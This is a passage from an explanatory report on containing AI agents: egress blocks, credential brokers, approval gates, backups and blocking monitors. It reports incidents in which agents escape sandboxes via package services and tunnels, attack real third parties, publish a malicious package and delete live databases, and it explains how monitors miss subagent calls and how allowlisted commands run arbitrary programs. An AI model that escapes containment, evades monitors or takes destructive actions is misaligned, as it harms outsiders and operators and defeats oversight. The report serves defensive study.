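Filtering an agent's commands is harder. One product that Eykholt and colleagues tested allowed only commands on an approved list, and its developers had left out the obviously dangerous ones. But two approved commands, one for finding files and one for editing text, had lesser-known features that run other programs, so the testers could run whatever they liked. A list of approved programs therefore doesn't reliably limit what an agent can do. Replacing the command line with a few purpose-built tools is probably safer where the job allows it.

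Detailed lists also make new mistakes possible. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, sets permissions at four levels, with complicated rules for which level takes precedence. Eykholt and colleagues warn that users may weaken their protection by accident, and that an audit can miss this because the policy is valid even though it isn't what the user meant. Lists also go out of date, as six national cyber agencies warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). A short list with a named owner may protect better than a precise one that nobody understands.

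A simpler approach is to restrict combinations of powers. In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, discusses a proposal that no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The email assistant in OWASP's example has all three. Removing any one would protect its user's private mail, although an assistant that can't send email is less useful. The proposal is meant to stop attackers, and it would not have prevented most of the incidents at Irregular, where the models needed only a way to reach outside systems.

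The Forum also describes CaMeL, a design that turns the user's request into a small program and tracks where each piece of data came from. The system can refuse to send anything to an address that came from a stranger's email, regardless of what the model concludes. This resembles Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, because each request carries a record of whose authority is behind it.

### Keys the agent never holds

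To keep an agent from reading or misusing keys, designers usually store them in a credential broker, a program that runs outside the sandbox. The agent sends the broker a request without a key. If the task permits the request, the broker adds the key, forwards the request and returns only the answer. Anthropic requires its evaluators to keep the keys to its models outside the test environment. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha (2026) places the storage and issuing of credentials in the trusted core of the system and treats the model as an untrusted source of code.

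The PocketOS agent found its token in an unrelated file, and with a broker there would have been no reason to keep it there. But if a broker adds an account-wide key to any request it receives, it becomes a confused deputy itself, and the agent could delete the same volume without seeing the token. The broker therefore has to check each request as well as hide the key. It is also one more service to run, and every agent that relies on it stops when it fails.

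Expiry protects against tokens that people forget to cancel. Suppose a team creates five tokens a week and never cancels any. After two years, 520 tokens still work, and an agent that searches old files may find one. If each token expires when its task ends, the old files contain only expired tokens. Expiry does little to prevent misuse of a token that is still valid. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so even a ten-minute token would have lasted long enough. Tokens therefore need narrow permissions as well as expiry dates.

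The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "adaptive least privilege" for granting a permission for one task and revoking it immediately afterwards. It lists this among the open research questions and notes that it is inconvenient for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day. The cyber agencies add that a system has to check the permission at every request. If it checks only when the agent starts, the agent can keep using a permission after someone revokes it.

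Separate credentials also make it easier to stop an agent. Participants in a NIST workshop concluded that isolating one machine may not contain an agent connected to several services, and that revoking credentials needs more attention, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. If ten agents share a key, cancelling it stops all ten, and the log can't show which of them acted. NCCoE (2026), NIST's applied cybersecurity centre, sees a similar problem when agents use people's credentials. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga recommends giving every agent its own narrow, short-lived and revocable credential. The reasoning is sound, but neither he nor the agencies give figures for how much harm separate credentials prevent.

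### Separate accounts for development and live systems

Replit now keeps development databases apart from live ones, but its applications look up both under the same name. If that lookup goes wrong, a development session could still connect to live data.

When development and live systems use separate accounts with separate credentials, an accident requires both a wrong address and a wrong credential. If a development agent reaches the live database by mistake, the database rejects its token because it is not valid for the live account.

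Users and runs also need to be kept separate from one another. In one of the two products that Eykholt and colleagues tested, a container could reach cloud storage holding copies of customers' code. In the other, data from one session remained in later ones, so one user might read another's files. The US agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Destroying the environment after each run also removes any files, accounts or passwords the agent left in it.

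Separation means paying for and maintaining two sets of systems. Invented test data also lacks the unusual cases that break real software, so developers are tempted to copy live data into the development account, which puts customer records back within the agent's reach. Finished work also has to move to the live side. If the agent can start the program that moves it, as in Goel's example of the build pipeline, it can get around the separation.

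### Approval, delay and backups

Approval works better when a person sees fewer requests. If only four of a run's 300 commands can't be undone, a developer can review those four for two minutes each and finish in eight minutes, instead of spending 50 minutes on all 300. The Frontier Model Forum recommends confirmation for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and the national cyber agencies want human approval for high-impact ones, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. The Forum also warns that oversight may be only an illusion when users click through requests without reading them.

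Approval offers little protection if the person can't see what they are approving. The developers of one product told Eykholt and colleagues that a user who tagged a problem report for the agent was "consenting to any and all actions" by it. But a stranger could hide instructions in the report that the model could read but the displayed page didn't show. The request for approval should therefore come when the agent is about to act and describe the action's effect, for example "Delete the live customer database, 1,206 records". The harness should write that description, since the agent's account may be mistaken.

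OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, has a mode in which another model reviews commands that need extra permissions and blocks risky ones or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each tested run from the Hugging Face incident. This is one of the few measurements of how well an approval gate works, but it comes from a single incident that OpenAI already knew about.

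Delaying deletions, as Railway does for 48 hours, gives customers time to notice a mistake and cancel the deletion without anyone having to approve each request. The delay uses storage and is inconvenient for companies with a legal duty to erase data quickly. It also doesn't work for every kind of mistake, since withdrawing a password two days after it was published is little use.

Backups limit the loss when all other safeguards have failed, provided that they are recent, that the agent's credentials can't delete them and that they can be restored. A firm can confirm the last condition only by loading a backup onto an empty machine and checking that the software runs. A firm with 40 bookings a day would lose about 3,600 of them if it restored a three-month-old copy, as PocketOS first did, but at most 40 if it restored one from the night before. A backup can't retrieve data that an agent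 has already copied or sent to somebody else.

### Names that nobody can own

Irregular's fictional company shared its name with a real website. Test designers can avoid part of this problem by using reserved domain names. In 1999 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, set aside a few endings that nobody can register, including .test and, for documentation, .example. Inside an exercise, the designers' own name server can direct "harbour-freight-lines.test" to one of their machines. On the public internet, that address doesn't lead to any machine, so a model that gets out by accident won't find a real site to attack there.

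Irregular plans instead to recheck its invented names before each run. Suppose an evaluator uses 500 invented names, 1% of them match a real site and each check finds 90% of the matches. The evaluator should expect five matches, and half a match on average will still get through. With reserved names, the number is zero and nobody has to repeat the check. (The figures are invented.)

Reserved endings protect only the address, though. Claude Opus 4.7 found its victim by searching for anything else that belonged to its target, and it could have done the same if the target's official site had ended in .test. Reserved endings also don't protect the names of software packages, such as the one Mythos 5 registered. Evaluators who use reserved names still need to check the company's name separately from its domain.

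The other drawback is that these addresses are unrealistic. No real company has a public website ending in .test, so a model can tell from the address that it is in an exercise. Public certificate authorities don't issue certificates for such addresses either, so the builders have to create their own authority. An unfamiliar authority was one of the clues that led Mythos 5 to conclude that the internet was simulated. The lack of realism matters a great deal in a test of how a model behaves when it thinks the stakes are real, but it probably matters less in a test of whether a model can break into a database, since it doesn't make the database any easier or harder to break into.

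An evaluator who needs realistic domain names could register them for a small annual fee each. Nobody else can own a domain while the evaluator keeps paying for it, and a stray attack on it reaches the evaluator's own server. For the most realistic exercises, this seems better than rechecking names or using reserved endings, though it also leaves the problem of similar names.

### An agent that may only install software

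Suppose the publisher has a second agent, which repairs the program that prepares its catalogue. This agent needs network access only to install Python packages.

OpenAI faced a similar problem in its research environment. Agents got their packages from Artifactory, an internal service that held copies, so they didn't have to contact public registries. But the agents could write files to the service as well as read them, many runs shared one credential, and the service itself could contact outside hosts. Agents first used the service to exchange messages and then to reach the internet. On 5 and 6 July 2026, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs and restricted the requests that agents could make. Within days, agents reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw in the same service.

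The publisher can reduce this risk by splitting the service in two. A *loader* downloads packages from the public registry and never communicates with the agent. A *package store* supplies them to the agent and never contacts the internet. The agent's commands run in a sandbox on a virtual machine, and the harness, outside it, sends in commands and collects the results. The rules fit on a page:

1. The sandbox may open connections to the package store and to nothing else.
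2. The store lets the sandbox read packages on the approved list and refuses all its other requests.
3. The store may not open a connection to any machine.
4. Only the loader may add packages, and the agent cannot start the loader.
5. The sandbox contains no keys. The harness holds the key to the model.
6. A separate firewall at the edge of the network blocks everything that the sandbox or the store tries to send out.
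7. Nothing in the sandbox or the store can change these rules.
8. Each run starts with a new sandbox, and an employee reviews the repaired program before anyone uses it.

When the agent needs a package, such as one for reading spreadsheets, it runs the usual installation command and the sandbox requests the package from the store. If the package is on the store's list, the store sends it. If it isn't, the store rejects the request and the agent reports what is missing. An employee then reviews the package and, if it seems sound, has the loader fetch it.

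Suppose an engineer changes the sandbox's rule to allow every destination while investigating a failed installation, then forgets to change it back. The next time a package is missing, the agent tries the public registry. Its request leaves the sandbox, but the firewall at the edge of the network drops it. The agent searches the sandbox for a credential that might help and finds none. The engineer's mistake has so far done no harm, and anyone who checks the outer firewall's log can find the dropped request.

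If the outer firewall were open too, the remaining rules would protect the publisher much better than they would protect anyone else. The agent couldn't change the publisher's listings, because it has no token for the distributor's website. But it could attack a badly secured site, or use a login that somebody had published online, as Google's model reportedly did. The design has two network rules because only those rules protect other people from the agent.

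Another mistake would be to let the sandbox upload files to the store. Agents in separate runs could then leave each other notes, as OpenAI's did. The notes couldn't get out, because the store can't open connections, and using a fresh copy of the store for each run would prevent agents from passing notes between runs.

The two firewalls help only if they fail separately. Suppose each is wrongly open in 2% of runs. If the errors are independent, both are open in one run in 2,500. If half of each firewall's errors come from a shared template, both are open in about one run in 100. OpenAI now requires two independent layers of network isolation for its high-risk runs, one at the sandbox and one around the wider cluster. A small company could get some of the same benefit by having a different person configure each firewall.

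The design has drawbacks. A missing package may hold up the agent for a day, the approved copies fall behind on security fixes unless someone runs the loader regularly, and packages that download extra parts during installation will fail. A malicious package on the approved list would still run inside the sandbox, and a careless reviewer could miss harmful code in the repaired program.

Public evidence for the combination is indirect. Anthropic searched the transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, but none of these had led to a compromise of outside systems. This is consistent with other layers having held, though Anthropic does not say whether the models tried to go further. In a benchmark that AISI and the University of Oxford built, every successful container breakout relied on a known misconfiguration or a published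 flaw, according to Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026). That supports fixing known weaknesses first, but OpenAI's agents were exploiting unknown flaws a few months later.

### Which measures would have helped

The table shows how each measure would have affected the main incidents. "Yes" means the measure would have prevented the harm, "partly" that it would have limited the harm or made it less likely, and "no" that it would have had no effect. The entries are inferences from the public accounts, except those marked with an asterisk, which are based on the developer's investigation.

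| Incident | Egress blocked by default | Allowlist of actions | Brokered, short-lived keys | Separate live account | Approval of irreversible actions | Tested backups | Reserved names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a real namesake (Opus 4.7) | Yes* | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Malicious public package (Mythos 5) | Yes* | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| Strangers reached through target machines (internal research model, early Opus 4.6) | Yes* | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | No |
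| Answers copied from GitHub (Kimi K3) | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Edits to a German wiki (OpenAI) | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Attack on an open-source project (AISI) | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Live database deleted (Replit) | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Live volume deleted (PocketOS) | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
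| Escape through unknown flaws (Hugging Face) | No* | Partly | Partly | No | Partly* | No | No |

Another general block would have made little difference in the Kimi K3 case unless it also blocked access to GitHub. A complete block would have protected the German wiki, but it would also have stopped the web research that OpenAI's agents were meant to do. Mythos 5 reached the internet using credentials from the exercise, so giving those credentials narrower rights might have closed that route. The Hugging Face attack is in the table because a design that handles only misconfigurations would have missed it.

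Network controls provide most of the protection when an agent could harm outsiders, but almost none when it deletes its own operator's data through a service it is supposed to use. An evaluator should therefore probably start with two independent blocks around the whole test network. A small company with a coding agent would gain more from a separate account for its live systems, a delay on deletions, and a backup it has tested by restoring it.

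Each "yes" assumes someone has set up the measure correctly, and nobody had in Anthropic's tests. The allowlist column probably overstates the protection most, because allowlists are the hardest to write.

An organisation that can't maintain several layers can still choose what it uses agents for. The cyber agencies recommend limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated this advice to individuals in August. Taken literally, the advice would rule out much of the work that companies now buy agents to do, but it is reasonable for a company with one administrator and no tested backup.

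## Checking settings and detecting their failure

A wrongly configured safeguard often produces no error message, so an operator may rely on it for months. The operator can check for the fault by testing the setting, for instance by trying to open a public web page from a machine that should be offline. Alternatively, the operator can watch the agent for actions that the setting should have made impossible.

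When agents rarely misuse a faulty setting, testing the setting directly is far more efficient than watching runs for misuse. An open network connection is present in every run with the same configuration, so one connection attempt from the right machine can reveal it before the first run. Harmful use of that connection may be very rare. Irregular found it in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations.

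### What a sample of runs can reveal

If exactly one run in 10,000 ends in an intrusion, a reviewer who reads *n* randomly chosen runs has a 1 − 0.9999ⁿ chance of finding at least one intrusion. The chance is about 10% for 1,000 runs, 63% for 10,000 and 95% for 30,000. Irregular's figure is an upper limit, so the real chances would be lower.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that the reviewer recognises every intrusion. A reviewer who overlooks half of them would have a 78% chance, rather than 95%, of finding one in 30,000 runs. Independence is also doubtful because intrusions cluster. If they all came from one exercise that made up 1% of the runs, a reviewer who read only other exercises would never find one. The rate within that exercise would be one in 100, so reading 300 of its runs would give a 95% chance of finding one.

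Before July 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few of them live. Generally, though, it ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts, and it does not say how large the sample was. Its first search found intrusions in six of 141,006 runs. A random 1% sample of those runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance.

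A reviewer can improve these odds by looking for any reply from a public address, which is more common than an intrusion. In a test that should be offline, such a reply proves that the connection is open, even if the model was only trying to install a package. If one run in 50 contained such a reply (an invented rate), checking 150 runs would give a 95% chance of finding one. This is still slower than testing the connection beforehand, and by then 150 runs have had access to the internet.

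### Tests before a run

Anthropic now requires evaluators to verify the sandbox and network configuration before every evaluation. A useful test has to start from each machine the agent might control and try any credentials it might find there. The publisher in the previous section could test its repair agent, which may only install approved packages, this way. The publisher would rent a small outside server and check the server's log to see whether a message arrived, even if no reply came back.

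| Starting point | Attempt | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Install an approved package | Installation works |
| Sandbox | Upload a file to the package store | Store refuses |
| Sandbox | Contact the outside server, by name and by numerical address | Nothing arrives |
| Package store | Contact the outside server | Nothing arrives |
| Sandbox, with its own firewall switched off and no agent running | Contact the outside server | Outer firewall drops the attempt |

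The first attempt rules out a broken network connection, which would let a machine pass all the other tests. The last is needed because one working firewall can mask a fault in the other. If the outer firewall is open and the inner one works, nothing gets out and the third test passes, but the publisher has only one working layer.

Operators can test permissions in a similar way, preferably on something worthless. The publisher could create a dummy listing on the distributor's website and try to delete it with the agent's token. PocketOS could have tried to delete an empty storage volume with its token for website addresses. On Replit's platform in July 2025, a dummy record added during development would presumably have appeared in the live application, revealing that the two shared a database. Each test would take minutes, but someone has to think of running it.

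Engineers can also review the configuration code, the text files from which many companies build their networks. Anthropic automatically reviews changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect. A review can cover every rule at once, whereas a connection attempt tests only one route. But the files may not match the running system, for example if an engineer opened a firewall by hand during a repair. Yin and colleagues also found that many wrong settings are valid values, so a reviewer needs to know what the operator intended.

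Anthropic also asks evaluators to have the model under test look for gaps. The model first analyses the configuration, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the test closely and run it without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. The model may try routes that engineers didn't list. However, if it would find a particular gap in one attempt out of 200, 20 attempts have only about a 10% chance of revealing it. Anthropic recommends testing at length because an evaluation with thousands of runs gives the model thousands more chances to find the gap.

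Tests of a sandbox's settings mainly miss indirect routes out. An attempt to open a web page from OpenAI's sandbox could have failed, as it should, without revealing that models could get out through the package service, as OpenAI's models did before attacking Hugging Face. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, suggest testing whether an agent that takes over a supporting service, such as a package proxy or the harness, can then reach the internet or other internal networks. The publisher's fourth test does a little of this by starting from the package store, but it would not detect an unknown flaw in the store's software.

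Outgoing connections can also let outsiders in. OpenAI reports that during AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol used a public tunnelling service, which relays traffic to an otherwise unreachable machine, to make a server in its test environment reachable from the public internet. To discover this possibility beforehand, a tester would have had to try making a tunnel from inside the environment. Trying to reach the environment from outside would not have revealed it, because no tunnel existed until the model made one.

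A test result is valid only for the settings in place during the test. If the publisher tests once a month and a firewall rule goes wrong at a random time, the fault will go undetected for about two weeks on average. Irregular typically completes an assessment in two or three days, so several could run with the fault in place. Testing before every run, and again after any change to the network, credentials, services or model, would catch faults much sooner. For runs that last a day or more, a script can repeat the connection attempt every hour.

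### How the incidents came to light

Nobody is known to have found Irregular's open connections by testing them. The companies learned of them from old records or from one another.

| Case | What revealed it | Delay after the activity |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three cases | Search of old transcripts | About three months for the earliest |
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | Collecting transcripts for METR | About seven months |
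| OpenAI, Irregular case | Notice from Irregular | Not public |
| Google | Notice from Irregular | Two to three months |
| AISI | General traffic alarm | Up to three days |

Anthropic first searched the runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, using AI agents to review them quickly. In August, while assembling records for METR, the company discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. The January intrusion was in that set. Because the mistake was in choosing which runs to review, even a perfect reading of the original 141,006 would not have found it.

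Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, which it said included non-cyber evaluations, training environments and the logs of subagents (helpers started by another agent). The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, for signs of internet access such as public addresses. Claude reviewed those in a second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

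This makes it unlikely that the records contain many more serious intrusions, but a few could remain. Finding four known cases again is a fairly weak test of a search. A search that caught only 80% of intrusions would still find all four about 41% of the time, if it caught or missed each one independently, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. Claude also never reviewed the transcripts that the first stage passed over, so the second stage could not find intrusions that the first had missed.

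Such searches are expensive. Charnock and colleagues report that METR and the research group Redwood Research spent roughly $400,000 on AI-assisted analysis of the Hugging Face incident, covering about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that almost no other developer could run a search as large as Anthropic's. It adds that reporting duties begin only when a company knows about an incident. A company that never searches its records may therefore have little to report.

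AISI discovered its incident much sooner, partly by luck. It had no monitor specifically for the evaluation, and the general alarm went off only because an agent used Tor. Ordinary connections to GitHub were planned and would probably have attracted less attention, although the agent could use those for harm too. After the alarm, AISI reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert readers, and it is now auditing older evaluations.

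Victims were an unreliable source of warning, since neither of the two that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. PyPI's automatic systems removed Mythos 5's package, but the run continued, and Anthropic learned of the package only from its own search. Even a victim that notices an attack may not know whose test caused it or whom to contact.

### Monitors that stop a run

A search months later can help victims change stolen passwords, but it cannot prevent the theft. Opus 4.7 was downloading email addresses about 25 actions after its first attack, so a monitor has to check each action before the harness carries it out.

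Anthropic built such a monitor after the July incidents. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into permitted and suspicious ones, looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks any action it flags, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside evaluators now also have to run a live monitor and give it the scope of the exercise, so that it can compare the model's actions with the permitted targets.

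Anthropic says its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents, but it has not published a catch rate or a false-alarm rate for them. It also built them after learning how those incidents happened, so new cases would be a harder test. More detailed figures exist for the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where a classifier checks proposed actions and blocks dangerous ones but lets the agent continue. Anthropic ran this classifier on the transcripts of its first three incidents and also tried a monitor that reviews records after a run.

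| Case | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Behaviour after a block, in limited replays | Review after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Often tried similar actions | Would probably have missed it |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Generally stopped attacking the real target | Would have flagged it |
| Internal research model | 7% | Rarely continued the attack | Would have flagged it, mainly because the model described the harm |

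The figure for the internal research model may be low because the attack resembled a normal capture-the-flag exercise, which auto mode had instructions not to block. Monitors can also be misled, so the absence of an alarm does not prove that nothing happened.

Ending the run at the first catch makes an imperfect monitor much more useful. Suppose a monitor has a 66% chance of catching each harmful action, independently of the others, and an agent attempts ten. If the monitor only blocks what it catches, an average of 3.4 actions get through. If the first catch ends the run, the average falls to about 0.5. If the monitor had only a 7% chance of catching each action, about seven would get through even if the first catch ended the run, so the monitor itself would still need to improve. Real catches are unlikely to be independent, since an agent that gets one action past a monitor may get similar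 ones past it too.

Stopping a run because of a false alarm spoils the test. Anthropic's ordinary cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents, but also the legitimate exercise, because the instruction to attack something triggers them. Irregular had pointed to the same difficulty in its August post.

When intrusions are this rare, even a very accurate monitor raises far more false alarms than real ones. Over 3,000 runs of 1,000 actions each, a monitor that wrongly flags one harmless action in 100,000 would raise about 30 false alarms. At a rate of one intrusion per 10,000 runs, the evaluator should expect only 0.3 real intrusions. An evaluator that can't accept losing 30 runs will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive.

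A sealed test allows a much simpler alarm. Its machines don't need to contact any public address apart from the permitted connection to the model, so a rule can end the run at the first other successful contact, without judging whether the action was an attack. This rule would have warned the operators at Irregular long before most of the break-ins. AISI could not have used this rule because it had allowed internet access. It needs a monitor that can distinguish downloading a tool from deceiving a maintainer.

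Monitors can be misconfigured too. Charnock and colleagues describe an assessment at Anthropic in which METR found that the company's internal monitoring missed all subagent calls. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its internal traffic lacked monitoring, yet its monitors of models' reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. High overall coverage gives little assurance if the unmonitored traffic comes from the riskiest tests. An operator can check for such gaps by having a test agent deliberately contact an outside server that the operator owns, then seeing whether the run ends and the right person gets the alert.

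### Outside assessors

A developer's own engineers may share the assumptions that produced a wrong setting. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work at the developer with access to its systems, staff and documents. The evaluators would check whether each agent's tools, credentials, data and computing power match its task, and how agents get additional permissions. They would also check which agents run in a sandbox, what can leave it, and how long a successful escape would go unnoticed. They would have to attempt escapes themselves to find out how long, because a written policy can't show this.

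Early assessments suggest that this kind of access is useful. In March 2026, METR placed one researcher, David Rein, at Anthropic for three weeks. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, he found expansive permissions and cloud jobs that ran outside the monitoring. METR and Redwood Research then each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a potential way for OpenAI's Codex agents to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

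OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. The public got only a broad summary of their 61-page report, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information without the assessors disclosing the redactions. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many agents could have used those permissions. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, with a narrow right to redact and a statement whenever a redaction affects the conclusions.

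Access has since expanded. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes METR's new arrangement at Anthropic, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November. But permissions may get less attention than the models' behaviour. The four assignments, as described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, mostly concern alignment and monitoring, and none focuses on agents' credentials or network access. Charnock and colleagues had recommended also covering security controls and permissions from the start.

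An assessor's findings also go out of date as developers change their systems, so Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessments to occasional visits. Automated connection tests can run between an assessor's checks, and the assessor can look for routes that the tests leave out.

Assessors can misconfigure their own systems too. METR (2026) disclosed that in May outside attackers had tried to reach its internal data through an access point it had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed. Separately, METR's initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties.

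An assessor at Anthropic or OpenAI might still have missed the open connections at Irregular, because Irregular was a contractor with its own network. The assessor could have asked the developer for proof that someone had tested that network, but checking the network independently would have required access to Irregular's systems as well. A developer could write that access into its contracts, including the right to try a connection from the target machines before each evaluation.
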